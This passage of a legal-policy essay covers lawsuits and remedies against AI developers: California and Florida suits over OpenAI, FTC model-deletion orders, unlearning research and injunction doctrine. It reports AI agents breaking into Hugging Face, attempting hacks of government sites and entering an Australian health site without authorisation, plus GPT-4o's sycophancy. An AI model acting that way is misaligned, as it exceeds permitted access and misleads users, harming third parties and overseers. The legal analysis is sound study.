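Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. A California law in force since 2024 lets the attorney general claim such profits even if the money never belonged to the victims. Private plaintiffs suing under the same unfair competition law can recover only what the defendant took from them.

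He also wants OpenAI's foundation and its operating company each to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, the penalties would total $3.5 million, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. If the judge instead counted each misleading statement, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted brochures and other communications individually.

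The attack earned OpenAI nothing, which is an obstacle to the disgorgement claim. It happened during an internal test, and no customer paid for it. Bonta could argue that OpenAI saved money by not isolating and monitoring its tests properly, and an expert could estimate how much. He could also argue that customers paid for ChatGPT because they believed OpenAI's promises about safety. That would put much more money at stake, but he would have to show how many of them would not have paid otherwise.

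OpenAI's reply bears on that second argument. Boone reports that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. A shared problem does not excuse a misleading statement. But if no lab was safer, customers who knew the truth might have bought from OpenAI anyway, in which case the statement produced little profit.

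*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, OpenAI could not rely on the law's usual tolerance for a first mistake. The disgorgement claim will still probably matter less than the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models.

### Orders to delete the model

The FTC first ordered a company to delete models in November 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to collect the profiles of tens of millions of people while claiming to collect nothing that could identify them. It then used the data to build ad-targeting tools. The order required it to delete the data and any algorithm or other work product that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it. The company had collapsed by then, so the order had little effect on it.

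The FTC repeated the formula, with small changes, against companies that were still in business. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, whose photo storage app had given most users no way to turn off face recognition, to destroy models "developed in whole or in part using" its users' face data. The owner of a weight-loss app for children received a similar order in 2022, as did the education platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring in 2023. Ring's order made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible. Avast sold its customers' browsing data after claiming its software would block online tracking, and in 2024 it had to pay $16.5 million and delete the models that used the data. Two data brokers received similar orders in January 2025.

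The FTC did not use the remedy every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to train speech recognition. Amazon had to stop using deleted recordings, but it kept the models it had already built.

By 2025 no court had ruled on whether the FTC can order deletion, because the companies had settled or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, gone out of business. Others have asked courts for the same remedy, including *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the destruction of every GPT model that contains its articles. It relied on a section of the Copyright Act that lets a court order the destruction of things used to make unlawful copies. The section doesn't require destruction, so a judge would still weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

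The FTC has become less keen on the remedy. On 30 March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of the "more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, concluded that the agency might stop using the remedy. The FTC has also withdrawn its order against Rytr, whose AI tool drafted product reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review cases begun under President Biden, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

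### Twelve years of OkCupid photos

Meador was speaking on the day the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid. The case shows how slow this process can be. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the face-recognition company Clarifai, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for the site's data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site handed over nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and the site placed no limits on how Clarifai could use the data.

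The FTC opened an inquiry after *The New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019. It accuses OkCupid and its affiliate Match of concealing the transfer since September 2014 and of trying to obstruct the inquiry. The agency had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. The order lasts 20 years. The companies pay nothing, because the FTC cannot impose penalties for the violations it alleged. The order has no deletion clause, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

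Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026 and told a member of Congress on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It said it had not shared the data with anyone else, but did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Twelve years after the transfer, the models may have had little commercial value left.

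OkCupid, which broke its promise to users, deleted no models and paid no money. Clarifai deleted its models, though it had not been accused of anything. The settlement also did not require OkCupid's founders to give up whatever they gained from their shares in Clarifai, which may have been their main benefit from the transfer.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Deletion makes more sense for some wrongs than for others. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of deletion. Data-based deletion responds to unlawful conduct in making the model, as with Everalbum, and aims to stop a company from profiting from its own wrong. Use-based deletion, which resembles a product recall, responds to harm that a model causes in use, even if it was trained lawfully.

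The pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought face-recognition systems from two outside suppliers and used them to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, staff stopped and searched a child because of a false match, and the system once matched a Black woman to an entry that described "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC did not allege that Rite Aid had collected its photos unlawfully, but in 2024 it barred the company from using face recognition for five years and made it delete the photos and any models derived from them. Those models might not include the one that made the false matches, which the suppliers had built. The five-year ban did more than the deletion to protect shoppers at Rite Aid, but neither prevented the suppliers from selling the same system to another chain.

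Lee argues that deletion often fails because different companies supply the data, the model and the product. Deletion can hurt customers who had nothing to do with the wrong while barely affecting the wrongdoer. This is a good reason to consider who holds the model and who profits from it before ordering its destruction.

### One blog post and a whole model

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to the FTC's words "in whole or in part". He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data makes the whole model subject to destruction. Under this rule, a court could order OpenAI to destroy its language models over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post. Ordinary disgorgement would not allow this, because it takes only the profit that came from the wrong.

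Wilf-Townsend thinks the rule has been reasonable because the FTC has mostly used it on specialised models that depended heavily on the unlawful data. With large language models, the rule would give anyone whose work is in the training data a threat out of proportion to their loss, and the developer might pay a great deal to settle even a weak claim. Supporters of the remedy answer that large technology companies need a severe threat, particularly since regulators don't catch every offender. Wilf-Townsend accepts that penalties can exceed the harm for that reason, but thinks they should still bear some relation to it.

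His alternative begins with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model would go on doing, and how much deletion would hurt the developer and the model's users. The judge should also ask whether a milder order, such as a filter on the model's outputs, would work. He compares the problem to a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and make the owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder made an honest mistake.

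The test is much fairer to developers than the FTC's rule, but it favours the largest ones, because a company can make any one person's data a negligible share of the total by collecting more from everyone else. Wilf-Townsend partly answers this problem by suggesting that many small claimants sue together, so that the judge weighs their combined interest.

### Anthropic keeps its models

The largest settlement over training data did not require the company to give up its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. In May 2026 a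 judge was still considering whether to approve the deal.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any model, which fits the judge's ruling that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping a library of pirated files but not by training on books. The authors kept their claims over anything Claude might write in future.

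It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement took away what the company gained from pirated books. The sum was based on the number of books and the threat of statutory damages, which US copyright law sets per work without regard to profit. It was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in September 2025, the month the settlement terms became public. Whether that was too little depends on how much the pirated books contributed to the company's growth, which no court had to decide because the case settled.

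### When 0.1% of the data is unlawful

Suppose a company spent $200 million training a language model on 13 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), the number OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. If just 0.1% of those tokens came from pirated books, that would be 13 billion tokens, or roughly 108,000 books at about 120,000 tokens each.

| What the developer has to give up | Approximate cost |
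|---|---|
| A share of the training bill in proportion to the tokens | $200,000 |
| A payment for each book at the *Bartz* rate | $325 million |
| The model, if it can train a replacement without the books | $200 million, plus the earnings lost in the meantime |
| The model, if it cannot afford a replacement | Everything the model would have earned |

The first figure is probably too low, because edited books are likely more useful for training than the average web page. The second is more than the entire cost of training. It is based on the amount the law sets for copying books, and a judge can learn little from it about what the copying was worth to the developer.

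Under Wilf-Townsend's test, a judge would probably refuse to delete this model if a supplier had assured the developer that it had the rights to the books. A fee for the books and a filter against reproducing them would address most of the harm. If the developer had knowingly downloaded the books from a pirate site, the case for deletion would be stronger, but still not overwhelming, because 99.9% of the data was lawful.

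The answer could change if the same 0.1% were private conversations between patients and therapists. They might account for very little of the model's general value, but if users could get the model to repeat them, the harm would continue for as long as the model ran. And if the developer used the conversations to train a version for counselling and sold it as a service, most of that service's value would come from the wrongdoing. A judge could then order the developer to delete that version and let it keep the general model, provided the general model had not been trained on the conversations.

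### Why deleting the data is not enough

A company trains a model by repeatedly running batches of data through it and adjusting its weights after each batch to reduce its errors. The trained model runs without the data, so the company can erase every photo or book it used and the model will work exactly as before. The company can't simply subtract the effect of one book either, because each later change to the weights depended on the earlier ones.

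Training data can sometimes be recovered from a model. In 2023 researchers at Google and elsewhere extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT, some containing people's names and addresses. A model can also do harm without repeating its training data. One trained on unlawfully obtained face data can estimate the age or race of people who were never in that data.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without training the whole model again. One method guarantees that the influence is removed. The developer divides the data into parts in advance, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove someone's data, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. But few developers of large language models could do this, because it requires planning from the start and tends to produce a weaker system.

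Most methods for large models instead adjust the finished weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, but the information often remains. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that models treated this way kept on average about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the weights to a coarser scale, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that as few as 16 steps of extra training could undo leading unlearning methods. These failures matter more for models that people can download than for hosted models, whose weights outsiders cannot alter.

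A more promising method is to apply unlearning to the model, then train a fresh model on its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports coming close to the robustness of full retraining with about 60–80% of the computing, although the models were small. For the $200 million model in the example, this would still cost over $100 million.

A court would also have trouble checking that unlearning had worked. Testers can show that a model retains information by extracting it, but if they fail, a better attack might still succeed. Examining the weights wouldn't be enough either, because a developer could in principle reach the same weights with or without training on a given item. The developer would have to show the court how it trained the model, with records that an expert could check.

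Unlearning also does little to take away a gain. If pirated books helped a developer launch early, the developer will already have won customers by the time its model unlearns the books a year later. Unlearning is much better suited to privacy cases, where the aim is to stop a leak, than to cases about profit.

### Copies and successors

A deletion order binds the defendant, and sometimes people who act together with it. It does not normally bind customers who hold their own copies, and if the developer has published the weights, those copies cannot in practice be recalled. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC tried to reach further by requiring the company to tell anyone who had received its photos to delete them and any models derived from them. The order did not bind those recipients, so it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million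 OkCupid user photos* noted that nobody outside Clarifai knew whether derived models survived elsewhere.

A developer can also pass on what a model has learned by training a second model on its outputs. The second model is never trained on the unlawful data itself, so whether a deletion order covers it depends heavily on the order's wording. Cambridge Analytica had to delete work product that "originated" from the data, which could well include a second model. Everalbum had to delete models developed "using" the data, and a lawyer could argue that a model trained only on another model's outputs was not developed that way.

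Inspecting a model's training data may not reveal that the model derives from an earlier one. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model, which is often the case within one company. An order that covers successors would therefore need to rely on the developer's records of which models were used to train others. It would also need to come before the developer has built several generations of models.

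### Europe asks whether personal data remains

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. It said an authority can fine the company, restrict the model's use for a time, or order the company to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If that data cannot be erased separately, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The authority must consider whether this is proportionate, and it can take into account whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

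The Board also said that data protection law does not cover the later use of an anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could get personal data out of it, through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data at all. The Board rejected that as a general rule and told authorities to examine each model.

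A European developer could therefore break the law in training, remove the personal data thoroughly, and keep a valuable model. The FTC's wording would have required the developer to delete the same model. The European approach protects people from continuing harm and burdens others less, but the developer keeps more of the gain unless the fine is large enough to take it away.

Either approach works only if the authority can enforce its decisions against the company. Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of face images from the internet, has received fines and deletion orders from several European authorities. The Dutch authority alone fined it about €30 million in 2024. Clearview says that it has no business in the EU and that European law does not apply to it.

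## Can an injunction stop an AI system before the harm becomes permanent?

OkCupid's users waited twelve years for Clarifai to delete their photos. An injunction can come much sooner. A judge can forbid a launch the week before it happens, or make a company switch off a feature during the lawsuit. Judges grant these orders sparingly, because at that stage they haven't heard most of the evidence, and a mistaken order can badly hurt a company that broke no law.

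### Why irreparable harm comes first

The leading case on preliminary injunctions in American federal courts is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court called too lenient. It lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged because the need to train sailors outweighed the risk to the whales. A filing in a 2025 suit against OpenAI, which Docket Alarm (2025) reproduces, quotes a Virginia court's demand for "a clear showing"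 on each of the four points.

*eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) governs permanent injunctions, which come after the plaintiff has won. A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent, and the appeals court for patent cases granted injunctions almost automatically after such verdicts. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice. A winning plaintiff must now show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money would not be enough to compensate for it, that an injunction would spare the plaintiff more hardship than it would cause the defendant, and that the injunction would not harm the public.

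Both tests require irreparable harm because a judge has little reason to act now if money can repair the harm later. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, describes a trade-off between accuracy and efficacy. A judge is most likely to be right after hearing all the evidence, but by then part of the outcome may be impossible to change.

Few harms are literally irreparable. Lichtman's examples are unjust imprisonment and the loss of a child's companionship. In other cases, the wrongdoer can't pay or keeps its money where no court can reach it. Most often, some sum would satisfy the victim, but the court can't work out how much. Judges could guess, and their guesses might be right on average, but Lichtman thinks they would usually guess too low because the rules of evidence count against speculative losses.

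Sidak, in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, is more sceptical. He argues that economists can now estimate most business losses with reasonable confidence, and that bankruptcy law and company takeovers already deal with defendants who can't pay. If he is right, copyright owners will find it hard to get injunctions against AI developers, and each new licensing deal will make it harder. Lichtman notes that judges had begun to refuse injunctions to patent owners who had licensed their patents to others, since the licences showed roughly what the patent was worth. A publisher that licenses its archive to one AI company gives courts the same kind of evidence for its cases against other AI companies. Someone whose medical history has leaked doesn't face this problem, because there are no licences to show what the loss is worth.

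### Weighing two possible mistakes

In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and economist, put the decision into a formula. Let *P* be the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* the harm the plaintiff will suffer without an injunction, and *Hd* the harm the defendant will suffer with one. Both count only harm that nobody can make good later. The judge should grant the injunction if

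*P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd*

The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting it.

Suppose patients sue to stop a company from launching a chatbot trained on their therapy notes, and the judge thinks they have a 30% chance of winning. If the chatbot launches and reveals their secrets, they will suffer $500 million in harm that no court can undo. If the judge blocks the launch and the company turns out to be in the right, the company will have lost $100 million. The expected loss from allowing the launch is 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, and the expected loss from blocking it is 0.7 × $100 million, or $70 million. The judge should therefore block the launch, even though the patients will probably lose the case.

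Now suppose the plaintiffs are music publishers, and the $500 million is mostly lost licence fees. A court could award them 90% of it after a trial, which leaves $50 million beyond repair. The expected cost of refusing an injunction falls to 0.3 × 50, or $15 million, while the cost of granting one is still $70 million, so the judge should let the launch go ahead. With these odds, an injunction makes sense only if more than about 47% of the plaintiffs' loss is beyond repair.

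The defendant may also be able to recover its losses. Federal judges normally require a plaintiff to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. A large company can post a bond more easily than a group of patients can, and the federal government doesn't have to post one.

*Winter* doesn't fit the formula well. A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning is not "likely" to win, so some federal courts would refuse the patients' request without weighing the hardships. Others still accept "serious questions" about the defendant's conduct if the hardships strongly favor the plaintiff. *Winter*'s requirement that harm be likely is a bigger obstacle for the gravest risks from AI. A 2% chance of $50 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, far more than most product launches are worth, but a judge following *Winter* could fairly deny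 an injunction because the damage is unlikely.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, treats some harms as irreparable because they are irreversible. He argues that it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep things as they are while people learn more. Like the price of an option, the premium buys the chance to decide later with better information.

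Suppose a company is about to publish a model's weights, and three months of further testing would cost it $10 million in delay. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which the tests would find, and flawed weights would do $200 million of harm once people had copies. Waiting saves an expected $20 million, so it is worth the $10 million. If the company instead kept the model on its own servers, it could withdraw it as soon as the flaw appeared, and the harm might be only $20 million. Waiting would then save an expected $2 million, less than the delay would cost, so the company should launch. The chance of a flaw is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the company can't take back published weights.

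Brooks (2023) builds a test for judges on a similar idea. He thinks that preliminary hearings are special mainly because the court will be able to reconsider its decision, and that judges should therefore weigh how much each choice leaves open as well as who is likely to win. For example, a judge can still allow the publication of a model's weights after a three-month delay, but cannot undo publication once it has happened.

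Delay can be irreversible too, which limits how much extra weight a court should give to preventing irreversible harm from an AI system. If a three-month injunction blocks a model that would have helped doctors spot a cancer, some patients will permanently lose three months in which they could have been treated.

### Gains that nobody can take back

Judges usually compare the harms on each side. Lichtman points out that a wrong decision can also hand one side an undeserved gain that no court can later remove. A company that keeps selling an unlawful product during a three-year lawsuit may come out of it with customers, experience and a lead over rivals that obeyed the law. So he adds the gains to Posner's formula. With *Bd* for the defendant's irreversible gain if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and *Bp* for the plaintiff's if the judge wrongly grants it, the judge should grant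 it if

*P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)*

In the publishers' case, suppose launching would give the developer a lasting lead worth $200 million. The left side becomes 0.3 × 250, or $75 million, slightly more than the $70 million on the right, so the judge should now grant the injunction. But if the publishers could use a mistaken injunction to extract an undeserved settlement of $50 million, the right side rises to $105 million and the judge should deny it.

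That instability is a good reason for caution, since nobody knows these numbers to within $50 million. Lichtman also concludes that caution is needed, and suggests that judges should acknowledge irreversible gains but give most weight to the merits, which they are trained to assess. If each side's possible gain equals its possible harm, the result under his formula depends only on whether the plaintiff has a better than even chance of winning.

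AI developers' gains from unlawful conduct are likely to be especially hard to take away. Lichtman observes that courts can often take away the cash from unlawful sales, but not so easily when the unlawful part is one feature of a car's rear-view mirror. Most training data similarly makes only a small contribution to a model.

### Song lyrics and Facebook posts

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a federal court in California to stop Anthropic from training future Claude models on their song lyrics. They did not ask for an order making Anthropic retrain or withdraw existing models. Judge Eumi Lee denied the request on 25 March 2025. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* explains that she did so because the publishers had not said how many songs the order would cover and their catalogues kept growing, so Anthropic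 could not have known for certain whether it was complying.

She was also not persuaded that the harm was irreparable. The publishers feared for their reputation, but that fear seemed to concern Claude's output more than its training, and the two sides had already settled the request about output. The publishers also feared losing licence fees from lyrics websites, which do not compete with Claude. Even if they had proved that loss, they had not shown that damages could not make up for it.

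Judge Lee's reasoning is sound on the evidence she had, but it does not account for how expensive it is to remove a song from a model after training. By the time of a final judgment, Anthropic might have trained several more generations of Claude, and an order restricting future training would then prevent much less. Lichtman's concept of irreversible gains would have given the publishers a better argument than harm to their reputation did.

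In the main German case, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Meta had announced that it would start on 27 May 2025. On 23 May the court refused the request on the merits. After a summary examination, it concluded that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data and that less intrusive means would not work as well. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta had told users of its plan, and that users could object or make their posts private. It also found no breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data.

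The plaintiffs asked about as early and as clearly as they could, and they still lost. If the court was right about the law, no version of the error-cost rule would have helped them, because *P* was close to zero. If it was wrong, the mistake is practically permanent, since Meta has now trained its models on the posts. A Dutch foundation made a similar request to a court in Schleswig that summer, but the court refused it because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent.

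### A company asks for protection from a law

Delay also decided the first stage of a dispute in Minnesota, where the AI company wanted the injunction. A state law against "nudification" bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Each violation can cost $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, claimed that the law breached the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection of free speech, and asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing it.

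Governor Tim Walz signed Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 7 May 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused emergency relief on 31 July, in an order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026), because xAI's delay in suing suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". In a brief opposing the injunction, the state had also argued that xAI alleged only financial harm, which is not irreparable.

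Frank's ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes. xAI's chance of winning matters because American courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable. If the law is probably unconstitutional, xAI can almost automatically show irreparable harm to itself and its users.

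On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said its tool already had "rigorous protections" against such images. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So it is unclear whether the judges thought the law was probably invalid or only that Frank had judged xAI's delay too strictly.

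This case has irreversible harm on both sides. Nobody can recall the fake images that people make while the law is on hold. If the law takes effect and later proves invalid, xAI can't recover the lawful images that its users would otherwise have made. Minnesota might also have argued that a government suffers irreparable harm whenever a court blocks one of its actions, an idea that the Supreme Court expanded in 2025 and that Yaradi (2026) criticises in *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"*. Taken literally, that idea would give the government an advantage in every challenge to an AI law, but it evidently did not stop the court from blocking this one.

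### Florida's request to halt new models

The most ambitious request so far came from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices and creating a public nuisance. On 28 September he asked a state circuit court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misstating the chatbot's safety, collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the same motion, he objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language.

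Florida's evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in, which California is also suing over, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report OpenAI's answer that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September. The motion was pending at the end of that month.

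Being in state court helps Uthmeier meet the irreparable harm requirement, because Florida judges have generally presumed such harm when the government sues to enforce its own laws. Federal courts are moving the other way. In 2024 the Supreme Court made the National Labor Relations Board meet the *Winter* test when it sought an injunction against Starbucks.

The motion also makes an unusual argument about how much an injunction would burden the defendants. OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported slowing down, and the company had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the motion says of the defendants. If OpenAI is already doing what the order would require, the order would burden it little, but it would also prevent little unless OpenAI is about to change course. A judge might reasonably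 think that a company under commercial pressure will do so.

The request has serious weaknesses. OpenAI and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but Walker and Lotz report that most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. Training a new model in California is also only loosely linked to a future injury in Florida, whereas the state clearly has the power to protect a child in Florida who is using ChatGPT today. The term "independent guardrails" is at least as vague as the publishers' list of songs. The judge would have to decide who counts as independent and whether a minor update counts as a new model. Uthmeier will probably do better with the requests about children.

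### Suing early enough, but not too early

Plaintiffs have a narrow window in which to sue. Before a launch, they can rarely prove that harm is likely, since the developer holds the test results and may not have run the right tests. OpenAI did not foresee the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. If plaintiffs wait until the harm is obvious, it may be too late to prevent most of it, and the defendant will argue that the delay shows there was no emergency.

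AI can also cause harm faster than even a fast court can rule. The Minnesota attorney general's office cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after an image-editing feature appeared on X, or roughly 270,000 a day. Frank ruled on xAI's emergency request in two days. If a victim had sued on the first morning and received a ruling that quickly, Grok would still have produced more than half a million images by then.

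### Orders that a model can obey

A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so that the defendant knows how to avoid contempt. The GPT-4o episode showed that some orders about a language model are much harder to carry out than others. The table lists orders roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Order | What the provider has to do | How a court could check |
|---|---|---|
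| Restore last month's version | Switch models | Inspect the provider's records |
| Block the service in one state | Filter users by location and account details | Try to use it from there |
| Never print the lyrics of nine named songs | Compare each answer with nine texts | Ask for the songs in many different ways |
| Never encourage self-harm | Retrain, test and monitor the model, with no guarantee | Sample conversations and argue over the borderline ones |
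| Build no new model without independent guardrails | Settle what "new", "independent" and "guardrail" mean | Inspect training records, with expert help |

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. It forbade OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics of nine named songs, either in its models or in ChatGPT's answers. GEMA sued over a short list of songs, which avoided the problem that defeated the publishers in California. OpenAI can keep the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers with a filter. Removing them from its models is much harder because of the weaknesses of machine unlearning.

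A system that makes billions of decisions will break almost any absolute rule. If a service answers a billion messages a day and fails once in a million, it will violate an injunction against that failure 1,000 times a day. The judge must then either treat each failure as contempt, which punishes the company for something it can't fully control, or excuse failures that happen despite reasonable effort, which leaves the company to argue about what is reasonable.

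In 2001, the music-sharing service Napster told a court that its filters blocked 99.4% of the songs that record companies had identified. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered the service to stay offline until they blocked 100%, and an appeals court upheld her. Napster never reopened in that form. Few judges would want to impose the same standard on a chatbot that people also use for homework and medical questions. A maximum failure rate, measured by an outside tester on questions that the company has not seen, would be fairer and easier to enforce.

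### Who must obey, and who gets protection

Like a deletion order, an injunction does not normally bind a stranger who has downloaded a copy. This is why files for 3D-printed guns kept circulating despite court orders against their release. An injunction also doesn't bind a rival with a similar model. If a court had stopped xAI from generating fake nudes, other websites could have continued until somebody sued them, whereas Minnesota's law covered all of them.

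A private plaintiff may also get a narrow order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may give plaintiffs complete relief but generally can't extend an injunction to everyone else. That case was about government policy, but a company could use the same reasoning. A family suing over a chatbot might win protections only for its own child's account. States suing on behalf of the public, as Florida did, are much better placed to seek a change to the whole service.

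### Speech, and a public that depends on the service

American judges are very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. AI companies argue that the same protection covers their products. In a current case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She disputes OpenAI's use of the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

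Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. A free-speech objection to an injunction is weakest against orders that don't depend on what the system says, such as an order to shut out an abusive user or stop an agent from opening other people's accounts. It is stronger against Florida's request to keep all minors off ChatGPT, because the Supreme Court has held that children also have free-speech rights and in 2011 struck down a California ban on selling them violent video games.

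Shutdown orders also become less likely over time, because once people rely on a service, a judge has to consider their losses. In 2006 the maker of the BlackBerry, then the standard email phone in government and business, faced an injunction for infringing patents. The US government warned the court that a shutdown would affect government employees. The company paid $612.5 million to settle before the judge ruled. ChatGPT has so many users that a judge is now very unlikely to switch it off, even to prevent a harm that would have justified blocking its launch. This gives companies a reason to grow quickly before anybody sues.

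### Where injunctions work

An injunction against a hosted AI service works best when it covers a single feature, group of users or version. The provider can make the change centrally, and anyone with an account can test whether it has. Many of these cases never need a ruling, because the threat of an injunction is enough. Anthropic's agreement with the publishers about Claude's output probably did more for them than the order they sought on training would have.

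Regulators with the power to give urgent orders can get results even faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. Italians lost access for those weeks, but the regulator could reverse the order once the changes were in place.

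The same authority acted just as quickly against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek said that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, and Italians who had downloaded them could keep using the model without DeepSeek.

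## Can a model be recalled after its weights have been published?

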